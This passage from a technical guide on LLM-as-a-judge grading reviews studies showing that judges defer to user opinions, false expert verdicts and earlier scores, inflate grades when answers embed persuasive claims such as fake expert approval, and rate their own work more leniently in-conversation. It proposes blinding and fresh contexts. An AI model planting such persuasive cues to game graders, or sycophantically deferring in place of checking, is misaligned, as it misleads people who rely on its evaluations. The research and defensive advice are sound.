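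The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. If judging works like answering questions, a line such as "the user will not see this grade" probably won't help, because the judge is using the user's opinion as information, not just being polite.

A user can also endorse one side without stating an opinion, by being one of the people involved. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one editor's username with "Me", changed nothing else, and asked four small models which editor's behaviour was more problematic.

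The judges blamed the attacker 66.7% of the time with the original usernames and 58.5% when the attacker was renamed "Me". Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62.4% to 42.8%, while GPT-4.1 mini barely changed, from 77.9% to 75.8%. The judges were almost as likely as before to report an attack, but less likely to blame "Me" for it. The effect was slightly larger when the researchers removed the attack itself and left only the earlier conversation.

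Calling an innocent editor "Me" made the judges look more accurate, mostly because some conversations had few speakers. In a conversation between two people, a judge that avoids blaming "Me" has to blame the attacker. In the version that included the attack, accuracy at naming the attacker rose by 13.1 percentage points with two speakers but did not rise with six.

The judges in this experiment assessed people, not answers, so the figures don't apply directly to grading. But a request to grade "my answer" against "my colleague's answer" contains the same cue, which neutral names such as "Answer A" and "Answer B" would remove.

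### Earlier scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an earlier score stays in the prompt. Eight models scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality on a scale from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score below the pass mark. The researchers had chosen that score at random, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

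Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown an earlier failing score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22.3 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its score by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that the presence of a failing score can matter more than how low it is.

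The prompt also gave an attempt number, which may account for some of the drop. The researchers tested only failing scores, so the experiment can't show whether a generous earlier score makes a judge lenient.

### False verdicts shown to judges that can check the work

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that can inspect the work resist a false verdict. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed a task. It could read the full record of the agent's work and use tools, such as database queries or web searches, to check the result. The five datasets had reliable pass or fail labels, which the judges did not see.

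Each judge first assessed a run three times without a cue, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the assessment with a sentence in the system prompt that contradicted this verdict. It said that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident either that the agent had met all the requirements or that it had left some unmet. The table shows how often the cue overturned a correct verdict.

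| Dataset | Correct passes overturned by a cue of failure | Correct fails overturned by a cue of success |
|---|---|---|
| Database tasks (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 61% | 34% |
| File tasks (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 50% | 18% |
| Web research (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 53% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench-Verified | 21% | 36% |

In one database task, the agent had to copy 200 customer records. Without a cue, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run. When told that an expert considered the run a failure, it ran much the same checks, wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, and failed the run because the expert had said so. In about 70% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge similarly reached the right conclusion and then deferred. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too early or invented a reason to change their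 verdict.

A judge's accuracy without a cue did not reliably predict how well it resisted false cues. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a cue, at 76.3%, but false cues cut its accuracy to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. However, Sonnet had produced the agent's work in two of the datasets, so part of its resistance may have been a preference for its own work.

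The wording of the cue mattered too. A hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert. In a separate test on failed runs, Sonnet marked which types of error each run contained. When a cue named error types as present, Sonnet marked 80% of the types it had previously left unmarked if the cue was attributed to a domain expert, and 38% if it was attributed to an earlier language-model judge.

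### Why the direction matters for a strict role

Cues of failure may work better because a judge needs only one unmet requirement to fail a run, but must find every requirement met to pass it. In one web-research task, the agent called a Chinese fiddle a "huqin", while the museum's label said "erhu", a type of huqin. Both the cued and the uncued judge found the mismatch. The uncued judge considered the name close enough, but the cued judge failed the run over it. Most work contains some debatable detail that a judge can use as grounds for failing it.

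The pattern reversed on SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. Brown and colleagues suggest that the agent's own tests may explain this. An agent usually stops when its tests pass, even if its fix would fail the hidden tests that decide the true result. Those passing tests support a false cue of success and contradict a false cue of failure. They also mention that the judges may have seen this widely used dataset in training, but Brown and colleagues tested neither explanation.

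The reversed dataset, SWE-Bench-Verified, also supplied more than half of the runs, so it can hide the asymmetry in a judge's overall figures. Across all five datasets, cues of failure overturned 23% of Qwen3-235B's correct passes, and cues of success overturned 28% of its correct fails. Without SWE-Bench-Verified, the figures were 55% and 24%, and all four judges were more easily pushed towards failure than towards success.

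This is a reason to be cautious with a strict role. Brown and colleagues did not test one, but a role that tells a judge to expect faults pushes it toward rejection, as a cue of failure does. If the effects add up, a strict judge that sees a false report of failure will reject even more good work, which will lower its TPR. A strict role might protect somewhat against false praise, but praise was the weaker cue on four of the five datasets.

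Some strict prompts may themselves act as cues of failure. When Sonnet was told that particular errors were present, it marked 46–65% of the error types it had previously left unmarked, depending on the phrasing. When it was only asked to check for the same errors, it marked 22–24%. In their strict prompt for essays, Song and colleagues told the judge to assume that the essay had flaws, which is closer to asserting that errors exist than to asking the judge to check. "Check whether each calculation is correct" might therefore cause fewer false rejections than "assume the calculations contain mistakes", though nobody in these studies compared the two.

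### Majorities and answers that praise themselves

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* measured how citing a majority affects a judge's choice. Judges compared two answers, one of which people had rated better. They then saw the same pair with a statement that most people preferred the worse one. The statement overturned 8.8% of o4-mini's correct choices, 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 43.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

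The effect can be quite different when the claim appears inside the answer. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 judges score incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. The sentences used seven techniques, including claims that a mathematics expert had validated the solution or that about 93% of people agreed with it, flattery, and appeals to the judge's own past assessments.

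All 14 judges gave inflated scores in at least some conditions. The study gives detailed results for four of them on six sets of problems, or 24 cases per technique. Appeals to past assessments raised the average score in 22 cases, claims of expert approval in 18 and majority claims in 11. When a solution claimed majority support, GPT-4o lowered its scores by 2.6% to 6.5% on all six sets. It may have treated the claim as irrelevant or suspicious because the claim came from the solution being graded.

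The increases were small. Appeals to past assessments had the largest average effect, 3.55%, which is about 0.12 points on a score of 3.5, and that average leaves out the cases where the score did not rise. The judges were already generous without any persuasion. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the incorrect solutions an average of about 3.5 out of 5 on most sets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them about 4.2. Some of this may be fair partial credit, but deleting the persuasive sentence would only bring a score back to that level.

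Small increases can still matter in a close comparison. When Qwen 2.5 14B compared pairs of solutions, adding an appeal to past assessments raised a solution's win rate from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. Combining two techniques could raise single-answer scores by up to 10.6%.

### Telling the judge to ignore a cue

If a prompt contains an endorsement, the developer can delete it or tell the judge to ignore it. Deleting it removes its effect completely, because the judge never sees it. Instructions to ignore a cue have had mixed results.

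| Cue and judge | Effect of the cue | Effect with an instruction to ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| False expert verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Brown and colleagues) | 18% of correct verdicts overturned | 5% overturned |
| Failing earlier score, GPT-4.1 on one summary (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | Score falls by 0.43 | Score falls by 0.46 |
| Wrong earlier label, GPT-4.1 on 219 messages (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | Accuracy falls by 7.8 points | No change |
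| Persuasive sentences, Qwen 2.5 14B (Hwang and colleagues) | Scores rise by 0.1–1.8% | Smaller rise for some techniques, little help with others |
| Narrator called "Me", four judges (Farzi and colleagues) | Blame for the attacker falls by 8.2 points | Not tested |

The instruction that worked for Sonnet warned that any earlier review might be unreliable or hostile, and told the judge to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. It may work less well in practice, because the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of cue the judge would see. Requiring the judge to cite evidence for every requirement helped much less, lowering the rate from 18% to 16%. This makes sense if the judge usually has the right evidence but defers anyway.

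Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment compares telling a model to ignore an earlier label with deleting that label. People had sorted a company's 441 messages into three categories, and an older model had mislabelled about half of them. GPT-4.1 then labelled all of them again. It got 175 right with a wrong earlier label in the prompt, 213 with the same label and a warning to disregard it, and 215 with neither the label nor the warning. In this experiment, the warning worked almost as well as deleting the label.

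With the warning but no earlier label, it got 229 right, so the warning changed verdicts even with no label to ignore. In the scoring test, it also raised GPT-4.1's score for the summary from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt contained no earlier score. An instruction to ignore a cue can shift a judge's threshold by itself, so a developer who adds such an instruction should measure TPR and TNR again.

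The test on persuasive sentences is less informative because it covered one judge and one set of problems, on which no technique had raised the average score by more than 0.06 points. That left little for the instruction to correct. Asking that judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of the persuasive sentences, because the judge repeated their claims in its reasoning.

Instructions can also make a model ignore too much. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. The models then followed reliable sources less often as well, including when those sources were right.

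### A request before and after blinding

Suppose a teacher sends a judge this request:

> I wrote this explanation for my class website and I'm really pleased with it. A colleague has already given it 9 out of 10. Please score it from 0 to 10 for accuracy.
>
> Question: Why is it warmer in summer than in winter?
>
> Answer: The Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. In summer we are closer to the Sun, so it is warmer.

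The answer is wrong. Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. But the request contains an authorship label ("I wrote this"), the user's opinion and an earlier score, and both endorsements favour a high mark. The blinded version contains none of them:

> Score the answer below from 0 to 10 for accuracy. It is meant for a school website.
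>
> Question: Why is it warmer in summer than in winter?
>
> Answer: The Earth's orbit is not a perfect circle. In summer we are closer to the Sun, so it is warmer.

The blinded prompt still mentions the school website because the intended audience affects how much detail the answer needs. It omits phrases such as "my class" and "my colleague", which show that the user has a stake in the result.

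A program can make these changes reliably if it builds the prompt from separate fields for the question, the answer and the grading criteria, and leaves out the user's message and any earlier scores. Praise inside the answer is harder to remove. A sentence such as "an expert has validated this solution" can usually be deleted, but in an essay about a medical treatment, a statement that experts recommend it may be part of the argument, so deleting every mention of experts would change the answer being graded.

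### When an endorsement is evidence

Removing an endorsement can also remove useful information. Suppose the colleague had written, "This is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in January." The verdict is an endorsement cue, but the reason bears on the answer. The developer can delete the verdict and the colleague's identity and give the judge the reason as reference material, so that the judge has the evidence without being told what to conclude. If the reason might be mistaken, the prompt can ask the judge to check it.

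A verdict given without reasons can also help. When Brown and colleagues' cue contradicted a wrong verdict, Sonnet corrected the verdict 30% of the time. Across the four judges, about a third of such corrections came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked the judge's access. Without a cue, the judge assumed that the claim was true. When given a cue that the agent had failed, it found an archived copy of the list and saw that the film was missing. The instruction to ignore earlier reviews reduced Sonnet's correction rate from 30% to 12%.

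Whether a verdict is worth showing depends on how often the reviewer is right. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy without the verdict and $r$ the reviewer's accuracy. Let $h$ be the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that a contradicting review corrects, and $k$ the share of its right verdicts that one overturns. If the judge and the reviewer make mistakes independently, and a review that agrees with the judge changes nothing, then:

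$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r\,h - a\,(1-r)\,k$$

The table shows the change in correct verdicts per 1,000, compared with deleting the review. It assumes a judge that is right 75% of the time and uses the rates measured for Sonnet, which are 30% and 18% without the instruction to ignore earlier reviews, and 12% and 5% with it.

| Reviewer's accuracy | Review shown | Review shown with the instruction |
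|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | −4 |
| 70% | +12 | +10 |
| 90% | +54 | +23 |

With these rates, showing the review helps only if the reviewer is right more than about 64% of the time. A user judging their own work would struggle to reach that rate, but a qualified expert might reach it easily. The expert's record has to be real, though, because a judge may give the same weight to any sentence that mentions an expert.

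Even a good review is more useful outside the judge's prompt. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time, showing its reviews to the judge raises the judge's correct verdicts from 750 to 804 out of 1,000, but the reviewer alone would get 900 right. If the judge grades without seeing the reviews, the two will agree on about 700 answers, and about 96% of those shared verdicts will be correct. The developer can accept those verdicts and send the other 300 or so answers to a person.

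## Moving the grading out of the conversation

If a developer asks a model to grade an answer it wrote earlier in the same conversation, the answer is in an assistant turn, where it looks like the model's own work. The judge can therefore tell that it wrote the answer even if the prompt leaves out every name, opinion and earlier score. If the developer copies the answer into a fresh context instead, it is in a user turn, like any other text that someone wants checked. The answer's wording and the judge's role can be identical in both cases.

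### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether this difference affects how well models correct errors. In one example, a user asks for 1 + 1 and the wrong answer, 3, appears either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Tsui gave such pairs to 14 open models that answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, and measured the gap as a "blind spot":

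$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

Accuracy here is the share of cases where the model still reached the right final answer. The average blind spot was 64.5%. A model that recovered from 80% of the errors in user messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies would have a blind spot of 65%.

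The models corrected the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so ignorance can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui blames the training data. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Reasoning models, which learn from text full of such corrections, had a small blind spot or none.

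The effect was much smaller for errors that the models had made themselves. When Tsui moved those errors into a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The experiment shows that where an answer appears can affect whether a model corrects an error in it, but it didn't test how leniently models grade.

### A challenge in conversation and side by side

Kim and Khashabi compared conversation with judging more directly. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and explain their reasoning, then paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

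In one version, the model received the challenger's full reasoning as a user's follow-up message. In another, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to decide which was correct. That prompt assigned no strict role. The researchers also tried follow-up messages that gave the other answer without any reasoning. The table shows average percentages over the eight models.

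| How the other answer appeared | Adopted overall | Adopted when the first answer was right | Adopted when the first answer was wrong | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, for judging | 43.6 | 31.1 | 55.7 | 24.6 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 | 66.4 | 21.1 |
| Follow-up: "The answer should be C" | 84.5 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 17.1 |
| Follow-up: formal request to assess "Answer: C" | 24.1 | 16.4 | 31.7 | 15.2 |

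The correction rate is the share of wrong first answers the model gave up minus the share of right ones it gave up. (Some rates differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the columns beside them because of rounding.) If exactly half of the first answers are right, accuracy rises by half the correction rate. Judging side by side would then add 12.3 points to accuracy, and the follow-up with full reasoning would add about 10.6.

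So the models switched much more readily in conversation but were only slightly worse at switching in the right cases. Signal detection analysis shows the same pattern if we count giving up a wrong answer as a hit and giving up a right one as a false alarm. Calculated from the averages in the table, $d'$ was 0.64 side by side and 0.54 in conversation, and the threshold for switching was 0.33 lower in conversation.

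The small gain in correction rate came from only two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. For the other six, the average correction rate was about 22.5 in both versions. GPT-4o mini went against the general pattern, adopting the challenger 37.6% of the time in conversation and 46.1% as a judge. The overall difference was not statistically significant for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4.1 mini.

The side-by-side prompt may also have been biased. About half of the challengers were right, but the models chose the challenger's answer 43.6% of the time, which suggests that they kept their own answers slightly too often. The prompt listed the model's own answer first, and Kim and Khashabi do not report swapping the order, so the cause could be a preference for the first answer or for the model's own reasoning.

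Wording mattered at least as much as placement in the conversation. The models accepted the user's answer 84.5% of the time when told "The answer should be C", but only 24.1% of the time when formally asked to assess the same unexplained answer, although both were follow-ups in the same conversation. If grading works the same way, a user who replies "this should be a pass" could overturn many correct failing grades without giving a reason. The questions were multiple-choice and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current judges.

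### Models grading their own code

A user's challenge draws a model away from its earlier answer, but when nobody objects, the conversation can make the model rate its own work too highly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this in ten models. The title is their term for a model's tendency to rate the same work more favourably when the work's position in the conversation makes it look like the model's own.

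In their test of grading, models wrote patches for bugs in real software and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed which patches worked. The researchers compared three layouts:

- **Same turn:** the model wrote the patch and rated it in one reply.
- **Next turn:** the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and a user then asked for a rating.
- **Fresh context:** the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation.

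They measured discrimination with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The measure doesn't depend on a pass mark, so a judge that adds two points to every rating keeps the same AUROC.

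The AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of every 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the judge put about 1 in the wrong order in the fresh context, 8 in the next turn and 11 in the same turn. If the ratings of working and failing patches form equally wide bell curves, $d'$ was about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7.

The loss came mainly from ratings rising more for failing patches than for working ones. A higher pass mark can't fully correct this, because the two groups' ratings now overlap more. This is a more serious problem than the one Kim and Khashabi found, where conversation mostly moved the threshold.

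The AUROC figures come from a single model, which the paper identifies as GPT-5 in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in another. The bias appeared in all ten models, but not in every task for every model. It was weaker and less consistent when models answered questions or rated essays. Sessions with many turns remain untested.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, and found no consistent change in the bias. This is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models had almost no blind spot, because Tsui measured whether a model repaired an error as it continued its reply, not how it rated a finished patch. Reasoning training teaches that kind of repair directly.

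In the fresh context, adding phrases such as "judge this fairly" and "objectively judge this" also barely changed the ratings. The researchers did not try these phrases in the same-turn or next-turn layouts, so we don't know whether a strict role could improve grading inside the conversation. The evidence that layout matters more than role is therefore indirect. Changing the layout improved discrimination considerably in this experiment, whereas the strict roles tested on essays mostly lowered every score.

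### Why tests on other models' answers miss the effect

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labelled answers, most of them written by people or other models. Khullar and colleagues similarly had a model rate another model's patches. The AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and next-turn layouts, even though the input presented the patches as the judge's own. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the patch, so it probably depends on the model somehow recognising its own work.

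This could easily mislead a developer. Suppose a team is choosing between a follow-up question and a separate grading call, and tests both on 500 answers collected from other models. The two perform equally well, so the team picks the follow-up question, which is simpler to build. In use, the judge grades answers it has just written, and its AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.92. The pass mark will also be wrong, because the team chose it using ratings that were not inflated.

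A valid test must use answers written by the model that will grade them. The developer labels these answers as good or bad, then has the model grade each one twice, once in the planned layout and once in a fresh context. A lower TNR in the planned layout, with little change in TPR, would be a sign of self-attribution bias.

Testing a judge on other models' answers can reveal a problem, but a clean result there does not guarantee a clean result on the judge's own answers. In some of the study's other tasks, such as rating the risk of actions on a computer, ratings shifted even when the judge had not produced the action.

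### Stated authorship and implied authorship

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model that it had written a patch had the same effect as presenting the patch as its own earlier reply. Models rated the security risk of insecure patches in a fresh context, with a prompt that said the model had written the patch, said another model had, or did not mention the author. Each model's average ratings under the three prompts were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Presenting the patch as the model's own earlier reply lowered the ratings by much more.

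Chae and colleagues' labels clearly changed the scores for sets of story constraints. This seems to be the opposite result, but the two results are closer when we express each gap between labels as a share of the scale's range.

| Experiment | Gap between "own" and "other" labels | Scale | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, code risk | Up to about 0.5 | 0–10 | 5% |
| Chae and colleagues, stories, all ten judges | 0.43 | 1–7 | 7% |
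| Chae and colleagues, stories, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.30 | 1–7 | 5% |
| Chae and colleagues, stories, GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 1–7 | 5% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | 0.20 | 1–10 | 2% |

The studies differ mainly in what they compared the gap with. Chae and colleagues tested whether it was larger than zero, with 4,800 gradings to detect it. Khullar and colleagues tested whether stated authorship could explain the much larger effect of place. A gap of 5% of the scale can be real and still be far too small to explain that effect.

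The choice of models explains some of the remaining difference. The largest gaps in the story experiment, about 0.65 points or 11% of the range, came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Khullar and colleagues tested older models and no Qwen models.

The wording of the labels may matter too. Chae and colleagues told the judge that the set was its own selection, "made earlier as most useful" for writing a story. This wording reminds the judge that it has already approved the set, whereas "rate your action" only identifies who acted.

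Labels might also have more influence where there is more room for taste, though the evidence is mixed. In the story experiment, labels moved originality scores by 0.53 points but coherence scores by only 0.29, perhaps because a judge can check a set for contradictions. However, they moved scores for whether the story was worth telling by only 0.32, even though that is at least as much a matter of taste as originality.

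Neither study tested stated authorship on answers that were simply right or wrong. The most useful experiment would vary the authorship label and where the answer appears separately, using the same answers and judges. Until someone runs it, it makes sense to use both precautions, grading in a fresh context to remove the cue from location and deleting the label to remove the cue from wording.

### Cases where a fresh context made little difference

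Other experiments found little or no benefit from moving the review out of the conversation. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as a ban on commas. A program confirmed that a small edit would fix each fault. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family did so in a new one.

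Models that had written the draft rejected 15.3% of these good edits, and other models rejected 20.4%, so the models showed no sign of defending their own work. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more). In an earlier pilot, where the prompt stated who wrote the draft, models accepted 44.3% of good edits to "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% of those to another model's draft, but the pilot had only 11 drafts.

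The main comparison changed the model as well as the context. Rejection rates were similar for the four models that wrote the answers, at 14–18%, but ranged from 9% to 44% for the models they were compared with. These differences in strictness could hide an effect of authorship. The task was also easier than grading because the edit showed the model what was wrong, and a model that readily accepts a correction can still fail to notice that its answer needs one.

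In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) did require the model to find the faults itself. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in the original session or in a fresh one. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were real with the share of planted errors that were found.

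| Review | Reported faults that were real | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session was significantly better than a second review in the original session, but not significantly better than a single review there. It did not find more errors than the single review, and any advantage came from fewer false alarms. The difference from the single review would have been significant if Song had not excluded one same-session run with unreliable records. The fresh reviews were in English and the same-session ones in Korean, which may also have affected the comparison.

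Planted errors may also be the wrong test, because the model did not make them while writing. Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias mostly disappears when the judge did not produce the work. Song also asked for a list of faults instead of a score, which may make the model less lenient, though this is only a guess.

A fresh context is therefore a sensible default. It probably helps most when a model grades work it has just produced, and least when the model doesn't know enough to find the error in either context.

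### Layouts to use and avoid

| Layout | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Answer and grade in one reply | Highest risk of self-attribution bias |
| Grade requested as a follow-up | Self-attribution bias, and exposure to the user's objections |
| New call that resends the old conversation | Same as a follow-up |
| New conversation with the dialogue pasted in and a question about a speaker | No assistant turn to defend, but the verdict may depend on the speaker |
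| New conversation with the question, criteria and answer in one user message | Best default |

Programs that use a model through an API usually send the whole conversation with every call, so a new call is not necessarily a fresh context, and it is easy to resend the old conversation by mistake. In the next-turn layout, Khullar and colleagues produced the bias just by inserting the patch as an earlier assistant turn. The program has to copy out the answer without the old turns. It should also start a new conversation for each answer, so that no earlier grades remain in the prompt.

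Pasted dialogue can bring back some of the effect of conversation. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) tested four older or small models on the same claims in two forms. One asked "Is this statement correct?" and the other attributed the claim to a speaker and asked "Is this speaker correct?" With the speaker version, Qwen-2.5-7B's acceptance of correct claims rose by 15.8 percentage points and its rejection of incorrect claims fell by 18.0 points, so its average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. GPT-4o showed no significant shift overall, but became more agreeable on social questions and more sceptical on graduate-level science.

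The direction of the effect can also vary by model. In an earlier experiment, *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) found that asking about a speaker made GPT-4o mini more agreeable and Llama-8B-Instruct too critical. A judge prompt should therefore ask "Is this answer correct?" rather than "Is the assistant right?" If the judge needs the dialogue to understand the answer, the developer can include the relevant part as background and put the answer in a separate field for grading.

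A user's objection to a grade also belongs in a new conversation. Kim and Khashabi's results suggest giving the judge the original reasoning and the objection side by side, without saying who made each argument. Running the comparison in both orders would show whether the judge favors the argument that comes first. If the user insists that the grade is wrong but gives no reason, the judge has no argument to compare, and the grade can stand.

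### What a separate call costs

A fresh context requires an extra call to the model, but this can be cheaper than a follow-up question in the same session. Song estimates that a separate review processes about 5,000 tokens, while a typical working session has grown to more than 50,000. A follow-up question makes the model process the whole session again, unless the provider has cached its calculations for the earlier text. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, 50,000 of them would cost the same as the 5,000 new tokens in a separate review.

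The separate call costs relatively more when the conversation is short and the answer is long. Asking for a grade in the same reply is then cheapest, because it adds only a few words of output, but this layout had the lowest AUROC. A developer who can't afford to grade every answer separately could grade a random sample that way and check how far the cheaper grades differ.

A second review by the same model may be less useful than one by a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the same 30 pieces to compare pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining the models.

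## Checking whether the assistant persona still shows

A judge with a strict role, a blinded prompt and a fresh context can still write like a helpful assistant. Persona leakage means signs of this persona in the verdicts or comments of a model with a strict role. Nobody can observe the persona directly, so a check has to look for specific things in the judge's output. The table gives hypothetical examples of a strict judge grading the wrong answer about the seasons, which says that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun.

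| Sign | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A harsh comment with a generous score | "The central claim is false. 7 out of 10." | Ask a second model whether the comment supports the score |
| Praise or reassurance when the prompt asked only for a verdict | "Nice, clear writing! 2 out of 10." | Count replies with extra text and search them for stock phrases |
| Advice or a new answer in place of a grade | "Summers are warmer because the Earth's axis is tilted." | Count replies with no usable grade and read them |
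| Concern about what the grade will lead to | "A low mark might discourage the author, so 5 out of 10." | Grade the same answers with and without a stated consequence |

None of these signs proves that a judge is lenient. The judge that praises the writing still gives the bad answer a low score. A judge can also show none of the signs and return only "correct" for every bad answer. Developers need TPR and TNR to measure leniency, though the signs can help explain it.

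### Comments that are harsher than the score

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models score 224 mathematics exam answers by high-school students, using a marking scheme that awarded points step by step. In one answer about sequences, the student checked a pattern on the first few terms without proving it in general, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini 3 Pro identified both faults but gave the answer 10 out of 14, while the human expert gave it 5.

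Gemini's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the answers. Two human experts who scored the same 50 answers never differed by that much. Mao and colleagues sorted 64 of Gemini's large disagreements by cause. In 26, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for a calculation error, and Gemini often gave credit for the steps that followed the error. Another 20 were over gaps in the argument, and 18 were over skipped steps or formatting.

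This looks like persona leakage, but the prompt may have caused some of it, because it included instructions to award partial credit and to reward correct reasoning even when the presentation was weak. With the same prompt, Gemini matched the expert's score exactly on 67.6% of solutions written by language models and 37.7% of the students' answers. A general reluctance to deduct points should have affected both groups, so Gemini probably also had trouble following the students' reasoning.

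Human examiners can disagree just as much about how many points to deduct for a fault. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached the right result but did not cite the relevant section of the law by number. Three model judges all named the missing section in their comments and gave partial credit. The three human examiners gave the answer 1, 7 and 8 points, and the models' scores fell between 1 and 7. A mismatch between comment and score is clear evidence of a problem only if the marking scheme specifies how many points to deduct for the fault.

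A second model can check large numbers of judgments for comments that don't match their verdicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B each answer, the criterion, and the judge's comment and verdict, and asked whether the comment supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, the comment supported the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict first than when it wrote the comment first. But the verdict-first judges also had a higher true positive rate and a lower true negative rate, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

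The more consistent judges were therefore the more lenient ones. A comment written after the verdict can simply justify it, so a high consistency score doesn't show that the verdict is right. The check is most useful for finding individual grades to review.

### Praise and advice in place of a verdict

If the prompt asks for only a verdict, any extra text is easy to count. Some developers try to prevent such text. The judge prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the model not to apologise or correct itself and to return only the letter A, B or C. That rules out visible praise, but the grading can be as lenient as before. A developer who uses this format could let the judge write comments on a small sample and read them.

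When a judge writes comments, a program can search them for phrases such as "great start" or "don't worry". A fixed list will miss new wordings. It will also flag some fair comments, because a judge may need to say that part of an answer is right. A better test of a positive comment is whether it names something specific and true about the answer.

Praise in a judge's comment deserves attention even when the verdict looks sound. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of users' work rather than flattering the users themselves. A judge assesses that same quality, so exaggerated praise in its comment is a reason to compare its score with a human grader's.

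When the judge gives advice or a fresh answer, its reply usually has no grade for a program to read, so the developer can look for such replies among those without a usable verdict. It helps to test with questions that invite assistance, such as "How do I fix this error in my code?", and answers that end by asking for help. If the judge starts to fix the code, it is following the request in the material instead of its role and grading instructions.

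### A change of tone without a change of verdict

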